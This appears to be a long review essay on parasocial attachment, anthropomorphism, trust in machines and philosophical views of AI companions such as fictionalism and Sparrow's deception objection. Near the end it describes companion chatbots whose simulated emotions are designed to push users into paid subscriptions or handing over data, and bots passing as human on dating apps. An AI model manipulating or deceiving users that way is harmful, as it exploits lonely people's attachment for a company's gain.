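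Derrick, Gabriel and Tippin (2008), in *Parasocial relationships and self-discrepancies*, found that students with low self-esteem felt closest to celebrities who resembled the person they wanted to be. Prompting these students to think of their favourite celebrity led them to see themselves as more like that ideal. The researchers suggest that people with low self-esteem may not get this benefit from real relationships. This may be because friends, unlike celebrities, could reject them.

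In this process, called assimilation, a person thinks of someone admirable and feels a little more admirable too. *How Parasocial Relationships Affect Our Self-Concepts* (Gabriel, Young and colleagues, 2023) reviews it alongside contrast, in which people measure themselves against the figure instead. Which of the two occurs depends on the person as well as the celebrity. In the three studies in *Social Comparison Parasocial Relationships and Attachment Style* (Paravati, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), people high in attachment anxiety felt better about themselves by assimilating celebrities they admired, while avoidant people felt better by contrasting themselves with celebrities about whom they had mixed feelings. So anxiously attached people, who expect to be hurt most by a loss, may also gain the most while the bond lasts, at least when they admire the figure.

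### Whether lonely people use celebrities in place of friends

These bonds may comfort people who feel rejected, but the evidence has mostly gone against researchers' decades-long assumption that lonely people form them because they lack friends. Cohen concluded in 2003 that parasocial bonds do not make up for any social deficit. Groszman cites a later review by Tilo Hartmann, who found no "simple and direct links" between people's social deficits and the strength of their bonds. Social skills seem to help people form these bonds, as they do with real friendships.

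PsyPost's *People with unfulfilled romantic needs form stronger attachments to fictional characters* describes two studies that point the other way. In both, single people had stronger romantic feelings for film characters than people with partners did. The second study found this for bonds that had lasted long after the film ended. These results don't necessarily conflict with the others, since a single person may still have plenty of friends, and having a partner may make a crush on an actor less likely.

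Stein's *Feeling Better…But Also Less Lonely?* offers another way to reconcile the findings. Most researchers measured loneliness as a lasting trait, but a television show might help someone feel connected on one lonely evening without changing their general loneliness. If so, a survey of lasting loneliness will miss an effect that an experiment can find by measuring mood a few minutes later. This explanation fits the Buffalo results well.

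Surveys taken at a single time also cannot easily establish cause. Suppose that loneliness leads people to favourite characters, and that the characters then make them feel less lonely. The two effects could cancel out, so a survey might find no relation between loneliness and attachment even though each was affecting the other. Recruitment can also skew results. Möri found viewers partly through fan pages, where people who had quietly lost interest in a series were unlikely to be. Such a sample can still show that stronger bonds go with more distress, but it probably overstates how upset the average viewer gets.

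Experiments solve only part of this problem, because researchers can randomly assign people to think about a favourite singer for six minutes but can't randomly assign a bond that has lasted for years. The Buffalo studies therefore show the effects of thinking about an existing bond, but not how a person's life would have gone without it.

Fans can also make friends through their attachment to a media figure. Groszman, who follows the Korean pop group EXO, became closer to a friend who was also a fan, and compares a shared idol to a mutual friend. An AI companion offers less of this because each user talks to a slightly different character. Users can compare experiences, but they have no events like concerts to attend together.

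### Celebrity worship

Psychologists usually study the harmful extreme with the Celebrity Attitude Scale. EBSCO describes its three levels as running from interest in a celebrity as entertainment, through intense personal feelings about the celebrity, to "borderline-pathological" attitudes.

*Intimate Relationships and Attitudes Toward Celebrities* tested whether people at the two upper levels have troubled love lives. The researchers asked 330 students at four universities about their romantic relationships, including how they behaved during conflicts. Some kinds of conflict behaviour and certain styles of loving predicted higher scores at all three levels, including the harmless one, so difficult relationships did not distinguish the worrying fans from the rest. The study can't show whether trouble with a partner leads someone to a celebrity or the other way round, and a student sample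 is poorly suited to studying a rare extreme.

Both of Horton and Wohl's danger signs would be hard to find in surveys like these. Someone who has given up all other relationships is unlikely to join a university study, and someone who believes that a singer secretly loves them may not think of themselves as a fan. The two signs are still useful for thinking about AI companions. A chatbot can replace everyone else in a person's life, perhaps more easily than a singer can, but believing that it responds is no longer a sign of delusion, because it does respond.

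### Whether attachment to an AI companion is parasocial

That change has led to a dispute over the word itself. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) apply parasocial theory to chatbots, arguing that a chatbot creates an illusion of two-way communication while the basic asymmetry remains. On this view, the user feels close to something that has no human experience and does not care about them. They also point to techniques that a 1950s radio host would have recognised, such as inviting people to talk about themselves and speaking of "our conversation".

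Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, use the same theory but concede that AI companions can "talk back", which no earlier parasocial figure could do. Other researchers think the label "parasocial" is too narrow because a companion can respond to the user, remember earlier exchanges and change the course of the conversation, as Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) summarise in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. De Freitas also draws a sharp distinction between AI companions and celebrities, based on seven features that might strengthen attachment. AI companions have all seven, at least in part, while celebrities clearly have only the appearance of an inner life.

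Some researchers prefer new terms for the relationship between users and chatbots, such as "artificial intimacy", and others study its effects without classifying it. Namvarpour and colleagues attribute the sense of reciprocity to three things a chatbot can provide without having feelings. It replies to what the user has just written, its memory gives them something like a shared past, and its consistent manner suggests that somebody is there.

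The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about what reciprocity means. If it means that each side affects the other, attachment to an AI companion is not parasocial. The viewers Horton and Wohl described couldn't change the relationship, and the hosts had to guess at their reactions, whereas a chatbot receives the user's words and adapts to them. If reciprocity means that each side cares about the other, "parasocial" fits better, provided that the system feels nothing. Even then, the asymmetry is different, because a singer could care about a fan but has never heard of them, while a chatbot takes in everything the user types but, on this view, doesn't care about them.

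Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 users of AI companions and followed 110 of them through four weekly chats with a plain chatbot. The sense of parasocial contact was among the factors most closely tied to how the companions affected people, so the parasocial concept does apply to AI companions. It has limits, though, because one of the measures concerns the feeling that the other party is aware of you. That feeling is an illusion in a television viewer but partly correct in a chatbot user, at least in the sense that the system has registered the message.

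Kaffee and colleagues identified 32 themes in 53 detailed Reddit posts about AI companionship. They matched 16 themes to attachment theory (including love, grief and constant availability), nine to anthropomorphism and only seven to parasocial theory. Even researchers who find parasocial theory useful thus apply it to only part of what users describe.

People become attached to what they experience, so the exchange between user and companion probably matters more for predicting how users will feel and behave than whether the companion cares about them. Whether it cares matters more for judging whether users are deceived. Research on fans is therefore a reasonable starting point for predictions about AI companions, as long as each prediction accounts for the companion's replies.

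### Predictions about loss and comfort

The first prediction is that losing an AI companion will hurt more if the bond is stronger, and more for people high in attachment anxiety. The link with bond strength has good support, since it held for both imagined and real losses. Evidence for the link with anxiety comes mainly from one sample of people imagining a loss.

The research predicts who will be most upset better than it predicts how upset they will be. Television viewers expected little distress, perhaps because they could follow an actor to another programme or watch old episodes. Someone whose AI companion changes overnight can reread old conversations but can't continue them with the same character. Users of AI companions should therefore be more distressed on average than television viewers, and some users' reports of grief after companies altered their companions suggest that the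 distress can be severe.

The second prediction is that an AI companion will soothe people in the short run but usually won't replace their friends. The Buffalo experiments support the first half. If writing about a favourite programme can protect someone's mood after a threat to a relationship, a conversation that responds to the person's own trouble should do at least as much. But the research on fans gives no reason to expect that lasting loneliness will fall.

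The second half is less certain because there are two possible reasons why fans mostly keep their friends. People may want human company regardless of what else they enjoy, in which case users of AI companions will mostly keep their friends too. Or celebrities may be poor substitutes for friends because they don't answer, ask about a bad day or help with a decision. A chatbot can do all three, so if this is why fans keep their friends, chatbot users will be much less likely to keep theirs.

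## Experiments on seeing minds in things and trusting them

Unlike a singer with fans, a chatbot may have no mind, but many people talk to it as if it had one. Psychologists have studied why people do this with alarm clocks, pets, robots and, more recently, AI companions. Some have also tested whether seeing a mind in a machine leads people to trust it, which is a separate and harder question.

### Why people see minds in machines

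Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed the theory that guides most of this research in *On seeing human*. Their theory is that people know far more about being human than about being a dog or a vacuum cleaner, so when they try to make sense of something non-human, their knowledge of humans comes to mind first and they base their initial guess on it. They can then correct the guess with other knowledge, for example that a vacuum cleaner has no nerves.

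Correcting a first guess that something has a mind takes effort, so people should see more minds when they are busy or distracted. Research cited in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) supports this, finding that people under heavy mental load are especially likely to explain a machine's behaviour by attributing mental capacities to it. Human-like features strengthen the first guess. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* gives eyes and a voice as examples of features that can make people think of a human being.

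The rest of the theory concerns motives. People want to understand and predict what is around them, and attributing a mind to something can help them explain its erratic behaviour. For example, someone whose computer crashes at random may feel that it is misbehaving on purpose. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues tested this in five studies in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* and found that people anthropomorphised things more when the things seemed unpredictable. This suggests that people will be more inclined to attribute minds to chatbots, even those without a friendly persona, because chatbots can answer the same message differently on different days.

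The last motive is the wish for company. Someone who lacks human contact may use a thing as a substitute, and the substitute works better if it seems to have a mind. This part of the theory matters most for AI companions, but it has been the hardest to replicate.

### Loneliness and the runaway alarm clock

*Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (Epley, Akalis and colleagues, 2008) reports three studies of loneliness. In the first, people reported how lonely they were and then rated several gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that its owner has to chase, and a torso-shaped pillow that gives hugs. Lonelier people were more likely to agree that a gadget had "a mind of its own", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Psychology of Exile*.

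That result could mean that treating clocks as pets makes people lonely, rather than the reverse. To test whether loneliness was the cause, the researchers made some people feel lonely in the other two studies. In the second study, people who were told that a computer had predicted a solitary future for them reported more belief in God, ghosts and other supernatural beings than people who expected a sociable future. In the third, people who felt disconnected were more likely to credit their pets with traits such as being thoughtful and considerate. Other unpleasant feelings did not have the same effect, so a bad mood alone does not explain the result.

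The gadget study had only 20 participants, according to the psychologist John Protzko's review published with Chambers (2022), *Are loneliness and free will beliefs associated with anthropomorphism?* In a sample of that size, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 to reach statistical significance, so any significant correlation will be large, whether or not the real one is.

Replications have had mixed results. The Open Science Collaboration, a large project that repeated published psychology experiments, repeated the study of supernatural belief with 78 people. It found insufficient evidence that feeling disconnected strengthened belief, according to a report published by Peer Community in Registered Reports. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, by the psychologist Jennifer Bartz and colleagues, again found a link between loneliness and seeing humanity in gadgets,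 this time among 178 people. It also found that people saw less humanity in gadgets after thinking about a close, supportive relationship.

In the largest test, by contrast, support for a link between loneliness and anthropomorphism ranged from weak to none. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, surveyed 885 Americans about gadgets, pets and supernatural beings, a sample large enough to detect a correlation as small as 0.07. They found better support for the idea that people anthropomorphize things they need to predict, since participants saw more humanity in gadgets that seemed harder to control.

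The researchers give some reasons for caution in Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750*. Many people gave the gadgets the lowest possible ratings, and if nearly everyone says that a clock has no mind, lonely people can hardly differ from the rest. The measures of anthropomorphism were also only weakly related to one another, and the gadgets, which were the same ones used in 2008, may have seemed dated. Low ratings should be less of a problem with chatbots, because people rate them higher, at least for thinking.

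The study also measured only chronic loneliness. It did not test whether people see more of a mind in a machine when they are temporarily lonely, such as just after a break-up. Experiments that induce loneliness have had mixed results, as Chambers (2024) notes in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*.

Other research suggests that loneliness and a lack of friends may affect anthropomorphism differently. In *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, which included 217 adults, lonelier people anthropomorphised more at present. People with more social ties also anthropomorphised more overall, mainly because they remembered doing so as children. PsyPost's *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* describes three studies in which feeling connected to others increased anthropomorphism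 of robots, though participants only imagined the robots from pictures, descriptions or a very short video. Sociable people may have more practice at thinking about minds, as children with imaginary companions seem to.

### Social rules without belief

Clifford Nass and colleagues argued in the 1990s that people can treat a computer socially without seeing a mind in it. In their best-known experiment, people worked with a computer and then rated how well it had done. They gave higher ratings when the same computer asked for them than when they answered elsewhere, as if to spare its feelings. When asked directly, people denied that computers have feelings or deserve politeness. Nass and Youngme Moon called such behaviour mindless, meaning that a few social cues trigger a familiar routine before people consider whether it makes sense.

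Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) and did not find the effect. She suggests that people apply social rules to technology only while it is new. A computer that asked for an opinion was a novelty in the 1990s, but by 2023 most people were used to dismissing pop-up requests for feedback. If she is right, people may become less polite to chatbots as the novelty fades. But chatbots give many more social cues than desktop computers and adapt to their users, so the politeness may last longer.

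Behaviour and belief may still differ despite the failed replication. Some studies cited by Banks and Li find that people treat robots as though they had minds while denying it when asked, and others link treating machines socially to humanising them automatically rather than deliberately. In Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley says that "you know it's just mindless machinery" and yet "you also think it's smart".

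### Thinking and feeling

People may judge thinking and feeling separately. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot, an adult and God, on 18 mental capacities. The answers fell into two groups, which the researchers called experience and agency. Experience covers capacities to feel, such as hunger, fear, pain and joy. Agency covers capacities to do things, such as planning, remembering and self-control. A dog scored high on experience and low on agency, a robot had moderate agency and little experience, and a human adult scored high on both.

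People hold something responsible for its actions if they think it has agency, and worry about hurting it if they think it has experience. Someone who sees only agency in a chatbot might blame it for bad advice but feel no guilt about deleting it.

Bertram Malle instead found three dimensions, as did Kara Weisman and colleagues, who named theirs body, heart and mind. Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, argued that one is enough. When each participant judged a wide range of humans, animals and objects, the ratings varied mostly along a single dimension, from less mind to more. Even in the 2007 data, experience accounted for 88% of the variation and agency for only 8%.

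These findings partly depend on what people are comparing. When people rate a list that runs from a rock to a grown woman, their ratings of thinking and feeling rise together, so a single dimension describes most of the differences. Chatbots are an exception, because they solve problems and hold conversations but most people doubt that they feel anything. In Banks and Li's study, members of the public rated AI in general at 4.2 out of 7 for agency but 2.3 for experience, and the two ratings were moderately correlated, at 0.48. So distinguishing agency from experience is useful for studying AI companions, even if it adds little to a comparison of dogs and rocks.

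The share of people who think chatbots have experiences depends heavily on how they are asked. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 US adults in 2023 and found that about two thirds thought ChatGPT might have at least some capacity for experience. People who used it more often gave higher ratings. In the same year, the Sentience Institute's national survey asked whether any existing AI was sentient, and one in five Americans said yes. The first survey counted everyone who would not rule out experience, while the second counted only people prepared to say an AI was sentient, and many people apparently hold a view between the two. Both surveys are three years old, and chatbots have since become much more capable and more widely used, so today's figures could be quite different.

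### Children, televisions and a mechanical claw

If people who invent friends also tend to see minds in machines, imaginary companions and AI companions may draw on the same ability. *Imagining Others' Minds*, by Rachel Severson and Shailee Woodard, tested this with 90 children aged five, seven and nine, and found a link between role play and anthropomorphism. The researchers asked each child questions such as whether a television has feelings or a tree thinks for itself, and scored the answers from 0 for "no" to 3 for "a lot". Animals averaged 1.5, while technology and inanimate nature averaged 0.6. On whether a television has feelings, five-year-olds averaged 0.7 and seven-year-olds 0.1.

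Children with an invisible friend saw more of a mind in technology and nature than children whose companion was a toy. Those who played with an invisible friend often scored highest. Severson and Woodard suggest that these children get more practice because they must imagine the friend's whole personality, without a face or fur to suggest one. A car or a mountain also has few cues to a personality. However, the invisible-friend group had only 19 children, and the study measured everything at one time, so it can't show whether the practice made the difference.

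The study also separates a weak form of anthropomorphism from a strong one. A person who shouts at a computer for updating at a bad moment, but would deny that it meant any harm, shows the weak form. A person who says their dog has emotions, and treats it accordingly, shows the strong form. Pretence resembles the weak form, but people who pretend know they are pretending, whereas people who shout at computers usually aren't thinking about it. Severson and Woodard believe the children in their study were sincere, because the children answered direct questions and gave most objects low scores. This is reasonable, although a child can also answer a direct question playfully.

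In the infant study by Moriguchi and colleagues, a readiness to see goals in objects came before imaginary companions. The 19 babies watched videos of a hand or a mechanical claw reaching for one of two toys. An eye tracker recorded whether each baby looked at the toy before the hand or claw reached it, which would suggest that the baby expected the hand or claw to have a goal. On average, the babies anticipated the hand but not the claw. Only their performance with the claw predicted later imaginary companions, with a standardised effect of 0.57.

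Seeing purpose in something that isn't human, then, was what mattered. But 15 of the 19 children had a companion of some kind, usually a personified toy, leaving only four without one for comparison. The range of plausible effects was also wide, from 0.17 to 0.89. Nobody has followed such children long enough to learn whether they grow up to see more of a mind in chatbots.

### From a mind to trust

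Trusting a companion can mean believing that it gets things right, believing that it means well, or being willing to confide in it. Each kind of trust needs its own evidence, because people rely on a calculator without supposing that it cares about them, and they write secrets in a diary that can't care.

The best evidence on trust in competence concerns perceived agency. In a 2025 study, Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Fleming asked 410 people to rate a language model's mental capacities, then gave them a task in which they could change their answers after seeing its advice. People who thought the model more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more capacity for experience took it slightly less often. This makes sense, because feelings do not help anyone answer a factual question and people might expect them to interfere. An earlier experiment by Adam Waytz,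 Joy Heafner and Epley found that people in a driving simulator trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice. Because the researchers added these human-like cues rather than only measuring beliefs, the cues probably caused the extra trust.

People's trust in a chatbot's goodwill seems to depend on what they believe about its motives. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) told people that a mental-health chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives, but the program worked the same way in every case. People who expected it to care found it more trustworthy and more empathetic. Most companion apps introduce their characters as caring.

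In *Virtually in love*, Koike, Loughnan and Stanton (2023) asked heterosexual women to play a romantic video game for about 35 minutes and flirt with a male character. The women then rated his mental capacities and how real the relationship had felt, including whether he had cared for them in the game. The two ratings were correlated at 0.42 among 61 women in one study and at 0.53 among 104 in another. Women who saw more of a mind in the character were also keener to date him if he were real. In a third study, however, playing the game did not predict how women behaved towards a real man they met afterwards.

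The women gave Clyde and Chris average scores of about 5 out of 7 for mental capacities. These scores are higher than those people gave AI in general or the AI companion tested by Banks and Li, even though Clyde and Chris only follow scripts and understand nothing. The women were probably answering within the story, as a reader might say that Hamlet feels guilty without thinking that Hamlet exists. A high score on a mind attribution questionnaire therefore need not mean that anyone has a false belief. People can also feel close to a character whether they only imagine its mind or think it is real.

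People can find it easier to confide in a listener they think has no mind, and so can't be shocked or think less of them. Confiding therefore doesn't always depend on first seeing a mind and concluding that it means well. In *It's only a computer*, Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) had people talk to a virtual interviewer on a screen. Those who believed it was automatic were less afraid to disclose personal things, and showed sadness more openly, than those who believed a person was operating it.

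People may find it easier to confess to a machine but feel closer to a person. Banks and Li cite a 2026 study by Tabea Kleinert and colleagues in which AI was better than humans at creating closeness in emotional conversations, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. An AI companion can offer some of the ease and some of the closeness if its user treats it as caring enough to listen but not enough of a person to judge.

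### Meeting Jackie

Banks and Li tested whether people find a chatbot better company when they see a mind in it. Describing the chatbot as having a mind or lacking one should make no difference if people follow social routines automatically, as Nass argued, but it should matter if companionship requires a partner with a mind.

The researchers recruited 46 people at places such as community fairs, shopping venues and a museum. Only two regularly used an AI companion. Half the participants read that a Replika character named Jackie "computes" its answers and has no mind or emotion behind it. The others read that Jackie "thinks" and offers connection based on "deep mind and emotion". Everyone then talked to Jackie for 15 minutes about whatever they liked and rated it on two aspects of companionship: a sense of being in step with Jackie and sharing the moment, and a sense that Jackie could inspire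 or improve them.

People who had read about Jackie's mind gave higher ratings for being in step with Jackie, but the two groups hardly differed on whether Jackie could improve them. The paper reports the first difference as 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, though its other statistics imply about twice that. Both groups still gave ratings below the midpoint, so reading about Jackie's mind made people less sceptical but did not convince them.

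This evidence is weak. The sample was small, and the planned check found no sign that the descriptions had changed how people thought of Jackie. In a later check, 12 of the 23 people who had read about a mind chose a description of Jackie as a warm, empathetic entity, compared with 6 of the other 23, but that difference could be due to chance. Also, only the text about a mind described Jackie as having "a warm personality", so people who read it might have felt more in step with Jackie because they expected warmth, whatever they thought about its mind.

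People's existing beliefs about AI were more clearly related to how they rated Jackie as a companion. Those who already thought that AI can feel were more likely to feel in step with Jackie, while those who thought that AI can reason and plan were more likely to think that Jackie could improve them. Together, the two companionship ratings accounted for 55% of the variation in beliefs about feeling and 31% of the variation in beliefs about thinking. Banks and Li conclude that there are two routes to companionship, one through a companion's apparent ability to feel and the other through its apparent ability to think. The two ratings were highly correlated (0.78), so the routes overlap a great deal. General enthusiasm for AI could also produce much of this pattern, because an enthusiast might rate everything highly.

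Banks and Li also ran eight tests of whether wellbeing changed the link between beliefs and companionship. In the one they highlight, believing that AI can think was more strongly linked to companionship among people who found their lives meaningful. They suggest that companions may most help people who are already doing well. That result was not statistically significant, and with eight tests, one was likely to stand out by chance. Loneliness made almost no difference to the link. The tests did not examine whether lonely people see more of a mind in Jackie in the first place.

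### Predictions about minds and closeness

The first prediction is that people will see more of a mind in an AI companion if they are lonely or if it has more human-like features. The part about features is safer, because names, voices and eyes affect how people see even cars and simple shapes, and Banks and Li cite evidence that relationship-seeking behaviour, emotional conversation and memory of the user do the same for chatbots. Companies choose all of these features when they design a product.

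The study of 885 people suggests that lasting loneliness has at most a small effect on whether people see minds in things. The effect may be larger just after a rejection, or in people with insecure attachment. Koike and colleagues cite a study in which women high in attachment anxiety or avoidance anthropomorphised objects more than other women did. In surveys of AI companion users, loneliness should therefore explain little about who sees a mind in the companion. A strong correlation would suggest that chatbots appeal to lonely people in a way that objects such as alarm clocks do not.

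The second prediction is that users who see more of a mind in a companion will feel closer to it and trust it more, even if they deny that it is conscious. The women who played romantic games felt cared for by characters they knew to be fictional, and people have long treated machines socially while denying that the machines have minds. But most of this evidence is correlational, and feeling close to a companion could also lead someone to see a mind in it. Randomised trials that measure anthropomorphism can help show which causes which.

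Seeing a companion as able to think should make users more willing to take its advice, but seeing it as able to feel should only make them feel closer to it. Seeing a mind in it may not make them confide more, since some people open up to a machine because they think nobody is there.

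## Philosophical accounts of whether users pretend, believe or are deceived

Clifford Nass's subjects were polite to a computer but denied that it had feelings, and many users of AI companions do the same. Suppose Joan tells her friends that her companion is only software, but after a week's holiday without opening the app, she types it an apology for being away. Philosophers would disagree about whether she is pretending or half believes that the companion missed her. Some would add that the company has deceived her.

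### Apologising as make-believe

Fictionalists think that Joan is taking part in make-believe. Voinea, Register and colleagues defend this view in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) and credit it to Joel Krueger and Tom Roberts, among others. On this account, a user can know that a companion has no feelings and still grow attached to it by treating it as if it were real.

The idea comes from Kendall Walton, who argued in 1990 that novels and films work like children's games. In a game of doctors, a cup can be a stethoscope, and anyone who joins in has to treat it as one. Walton called such objects props. The text of a novel is also a prop, because it determines what readers are supposed to imagine. The resulting feelings are strong even though people don't believe what they are imagining. Snakes in a horror film can frighten a viewer who knows there are none in the room.

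The pretence need not involve conscious imagining. Someone who says "you're welcome" to a supermarket checkout acts as if the machine had thanked them, without first picturing a polite person inside it, and Joan can type "sorry" in the same way. Other users pretend deliberately. One person who talked to a chatbot imitating a dead relative told researchers, "I just wanted to pretend it was really him." A woman who had made ChatGPT into a boyfriend called Leo told a reporter, "I don't actually believe he's real." Voinea and colleagues treat such remarks as evidence for fictionalism. The remarks are some evidence for it, though people talking to a reporter have an obvious reason to sound sensible.

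Joan's apology also depends on what she imagines the companion doing while she was away. People who watch *Mary Poppins* assume that she goes on existing between scenes, and sitcom fans may wonder what the characters have done since the last episode. Fictionalists suggest that chatbot users do the same, and that they invest more feeling in a character the more they imagine it having a life of its own. Joan presumably imagines that her companion spent the week waiting for her. The main example is the musician Holly Herndon, who made an album with an AI system called Spawn and described it as a member of the ensemble while saying that it was not conscious. One musician's case can't show that users generally become more attached as they imagine a fuller life for the companion, but a survey could test this by asking users what their companion does when they log off.

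Roberts has since claimed that people don't worry about chatbots being bored or lonely between conversations and have few qualms about wiping their memories, according to the University of Exeter's *"Fictional" chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* (2026). Joan's apology looks like a counterexample, but a fictionalist can answer that it is part of the story and that what matters is how she behaves outside it. She did not cut her holiday short. If she had paid for hotel internet every night so that the companion wouldn't be lonely, it would be much harder to say that she was pretending. The claim about wiping memories seems too general, given how many users have grieved when a company altered their companion.

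### The words on the screen as props

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, reached a similar view by asking whether a chatbot's words mean anything. According to some theories of language, words have meaning only if the speaker intends to communicate something. Other theories require the speaker to be following social conventions, which involves being able to do otherwise. Mallory thinks that current chatbots meet neither condition, so their words would be meaningless under these theories, even though people plainly learn things from them.

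Mallory's solution is to treat the text as a prop. When "I missed you" appears on Joan's screen, the words are literally meaningless, but in her game they count as the companion saying it missed her. The words can play this role even if no one meant them. Walton imagined cracks in a rock that happened to spell out a story about three bears, and pointed out that people could still read and enjoy it.

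Mallory tests the theory on the famous case of the secretary to Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA. The secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of "powerful delusional thinking". Mallory replies that if the secretary had thought the program was intelligent, she should have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and might have worried about switching it off at night. More likely, she was typing about something private and didn't want a colleague to watch. Mallory considers her no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, but concedes that Weizenbaum was there to see her and Mallory was not.

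This test for belief is useful because a real belief has consequences beyond a single remark. It suggests that Joan does not believe something suffered in her absence, since she has drawn none of the conclusions that would follow.

Mallory's wider argument, that make-believe is more plausible than delusion on an enormous scale, is weaker because it considers only those two options. Joan could also be apologising out of habit, as Nass would have said, without imagining anything. If pretence can be as unreflective as answering a checkout machine, it is hard to tell apart from habit. One difference is that people who are pretending can usually add to the story. Joan could probably say how her companion spent the week, but people who answer a checkout machine have no such story about it. She could also be unsure, like the many people who won't rule out that ChatGPT has experiences, and so be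 neither simply pretending nor firmly convinced. Mallory accepts that some people are simply mistaken, such as those who argue with a Twitter bot because they believe it is a person.

### Robots as depictions

In a related theory from 2023, Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer argued that people see a social robot as a depiction of an agent, much as they see a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. An onlooker can attend to the machine itself, to the machine as a portrayal, or to the character it portrays. Clark and Fischer wrote mainly about robots with bodies, but the theory extends easily to Joan. She apologises to the character, but if the app crashes halfway through her message, she turns her attention to the software and complains to the company.

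In a commentary published alongside the article, Kurt Gray and two colleagues argued that when something moves and talks, people treat it as a real agent with a mind, not a depiction of one. The theory can explain much of this, because people engrossed in a film also react as though the events were happening, and their reactions don't show what they think they are watching. In another commentary, Bertram Malle and Xuan Zhao raised a harder problem, which is that Clark and Fischer sometimes claim that robots are depictions and sometimes that people think of them as depictions. A robot could be a depiction even if its owner took it for a living thing, so an account of what robots are cannot show how many owners are confused.

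The comparison with a ventriloquist is still helpful because it includes whoever is behind the character, whom the other accounts tend to leave out. If a dummy insults a man in the audience, he blames the ventriloquist. Similarly, Joan can hold a company responsible if its character makes her feel guilty about going on holiday.

### Whether there is anyone to apologise to

Fictionalists assume that Joan's companion has no mind. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) examine whether the characters that language models simulate could have beliefs, desires and intentions. The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that chatbot characters are only projections in the user's mind, which would make them much like Wilson, the volleyball that the castaway Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If Birch is wrong, Joan's apology could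 be an ordinary one, and she would be mistaken when she tells her friends that the companion is only software.

Roberts doubts that chatbots have minds, because feelings and perceptions seem to depend on having a living body. His paper's abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt* (2026), presents this as a challenge to the view that they do have minds, not a proof that they don't. Whether chatbots have minds also affects what counts as deception, since a companion's claim to have feelings is false only if it has none.

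### The deception objection

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, has argued against artificial companions for more than twenty years. In *The march of the robot dogs* (2002), he argued that most of the benefits of robot pets for lonely older people depend on the owner mistaking the robot for a real animal, whether consciously or not. He held that owners must "systematically delude themselves" to gain much from the robot, which violates a weak duty to see the world accurately. He concluded that it is unethical to design robots that encourage the delusion. *In the hands of machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) added that it is unethical to try to replace real social interaction with robots.

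Sparrow would not be satisfied by Joan's remark that her companion is only software, because the mistake can be unconscious. He could treat the apology as a sign of this mistake. But if any warmth towards a machine counts as evidence of a hidden delusion, it is hard to see how Joan could prove that she isn't deluded.

Other philosophers answered by comparing robots with fiction and toys. *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* (2016) draws on research into why people respond emotionally to invented characters, and argues that affection for a robot pet need not be sentimental. According to a summary by Lancaster University, Mark Coeckelbergh likened people's relations with robots to children's bonds with dolls and teddy bears. On either view, a willing user is no more deceived than someone who cries over a novel. In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott asks what counts as deceptive design,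 and notes that Sparrow and Sparrow consider any use of a robot as a companion deceptive. That definition is too broad to distinguish a robot whose owner knows exactly what it is from one that fools its owner.

The comparison with novels answers the charge of deception well, but it doesn't address another of Sparrow's arguments. In *Robots in aged care* (2015), Sparrow judges how well people's lives are going by objective goods as well as by how happy they feel. One of these goods is recognition by other people, and he distinguishes genuine recognition from an ersatz kind. His recent paper *Against Imaginary Friends* applies similar reasoning to chatbots. In Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection* (2026), he grants that talking to a chatbot may briefly ease people's loneliness, but says this "doesn't change the fact that they're still alone".

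Joan could accept every fact about her companion and still be alone in this sense. Someone reading a novel is alone in the same way, but nobody offers novels as a replacement for visitors. An article from the Prindle Institute (2025) makes a similar point about imaginary friends and pet rocks, which people don't seriously propose as solutions to loneliness. How much Joan loses depends on how much human contact she would otherwise have. Sparrow warns that every interaction an older person has with a robot is one less opportunity for human contact. This is a serious worry in a care home that cuts its staff after buying robots, but it is less persuasive when someone talks to a chatbot at three in the morning because nobody else is awake.

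### Knowing the truth and giving in anyway

A common state lies between pretending and being fooled. In *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked*, Emilia Kaczmarek imagines a man who knows that his AI girlfriend is a bot but lets himself be seduced by her simulated emotions. Being told that she adores him makes him feel less lonely and more attractive. Kaczmarek argues that he may be breaking a duty to try not to be wrong about himself and the world, but that other values can outweigh this duty and he will rarely deserve blame. He might reasonably tell himself not to settle for a simulation, but other people may have no right to tell him so.

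Kaczmarek blames companies in clearer cases. A chatbot that passes as human on a dating app is deceptive. So is a companion whose displays of emotion are meant to manipulate users into buying a premium subscription or giving away private data, even if they know it is a bot. A companion with no such purpose is deceptive only in a much weaker sense, which applies to any virtual assistant with a sympathetic manner.

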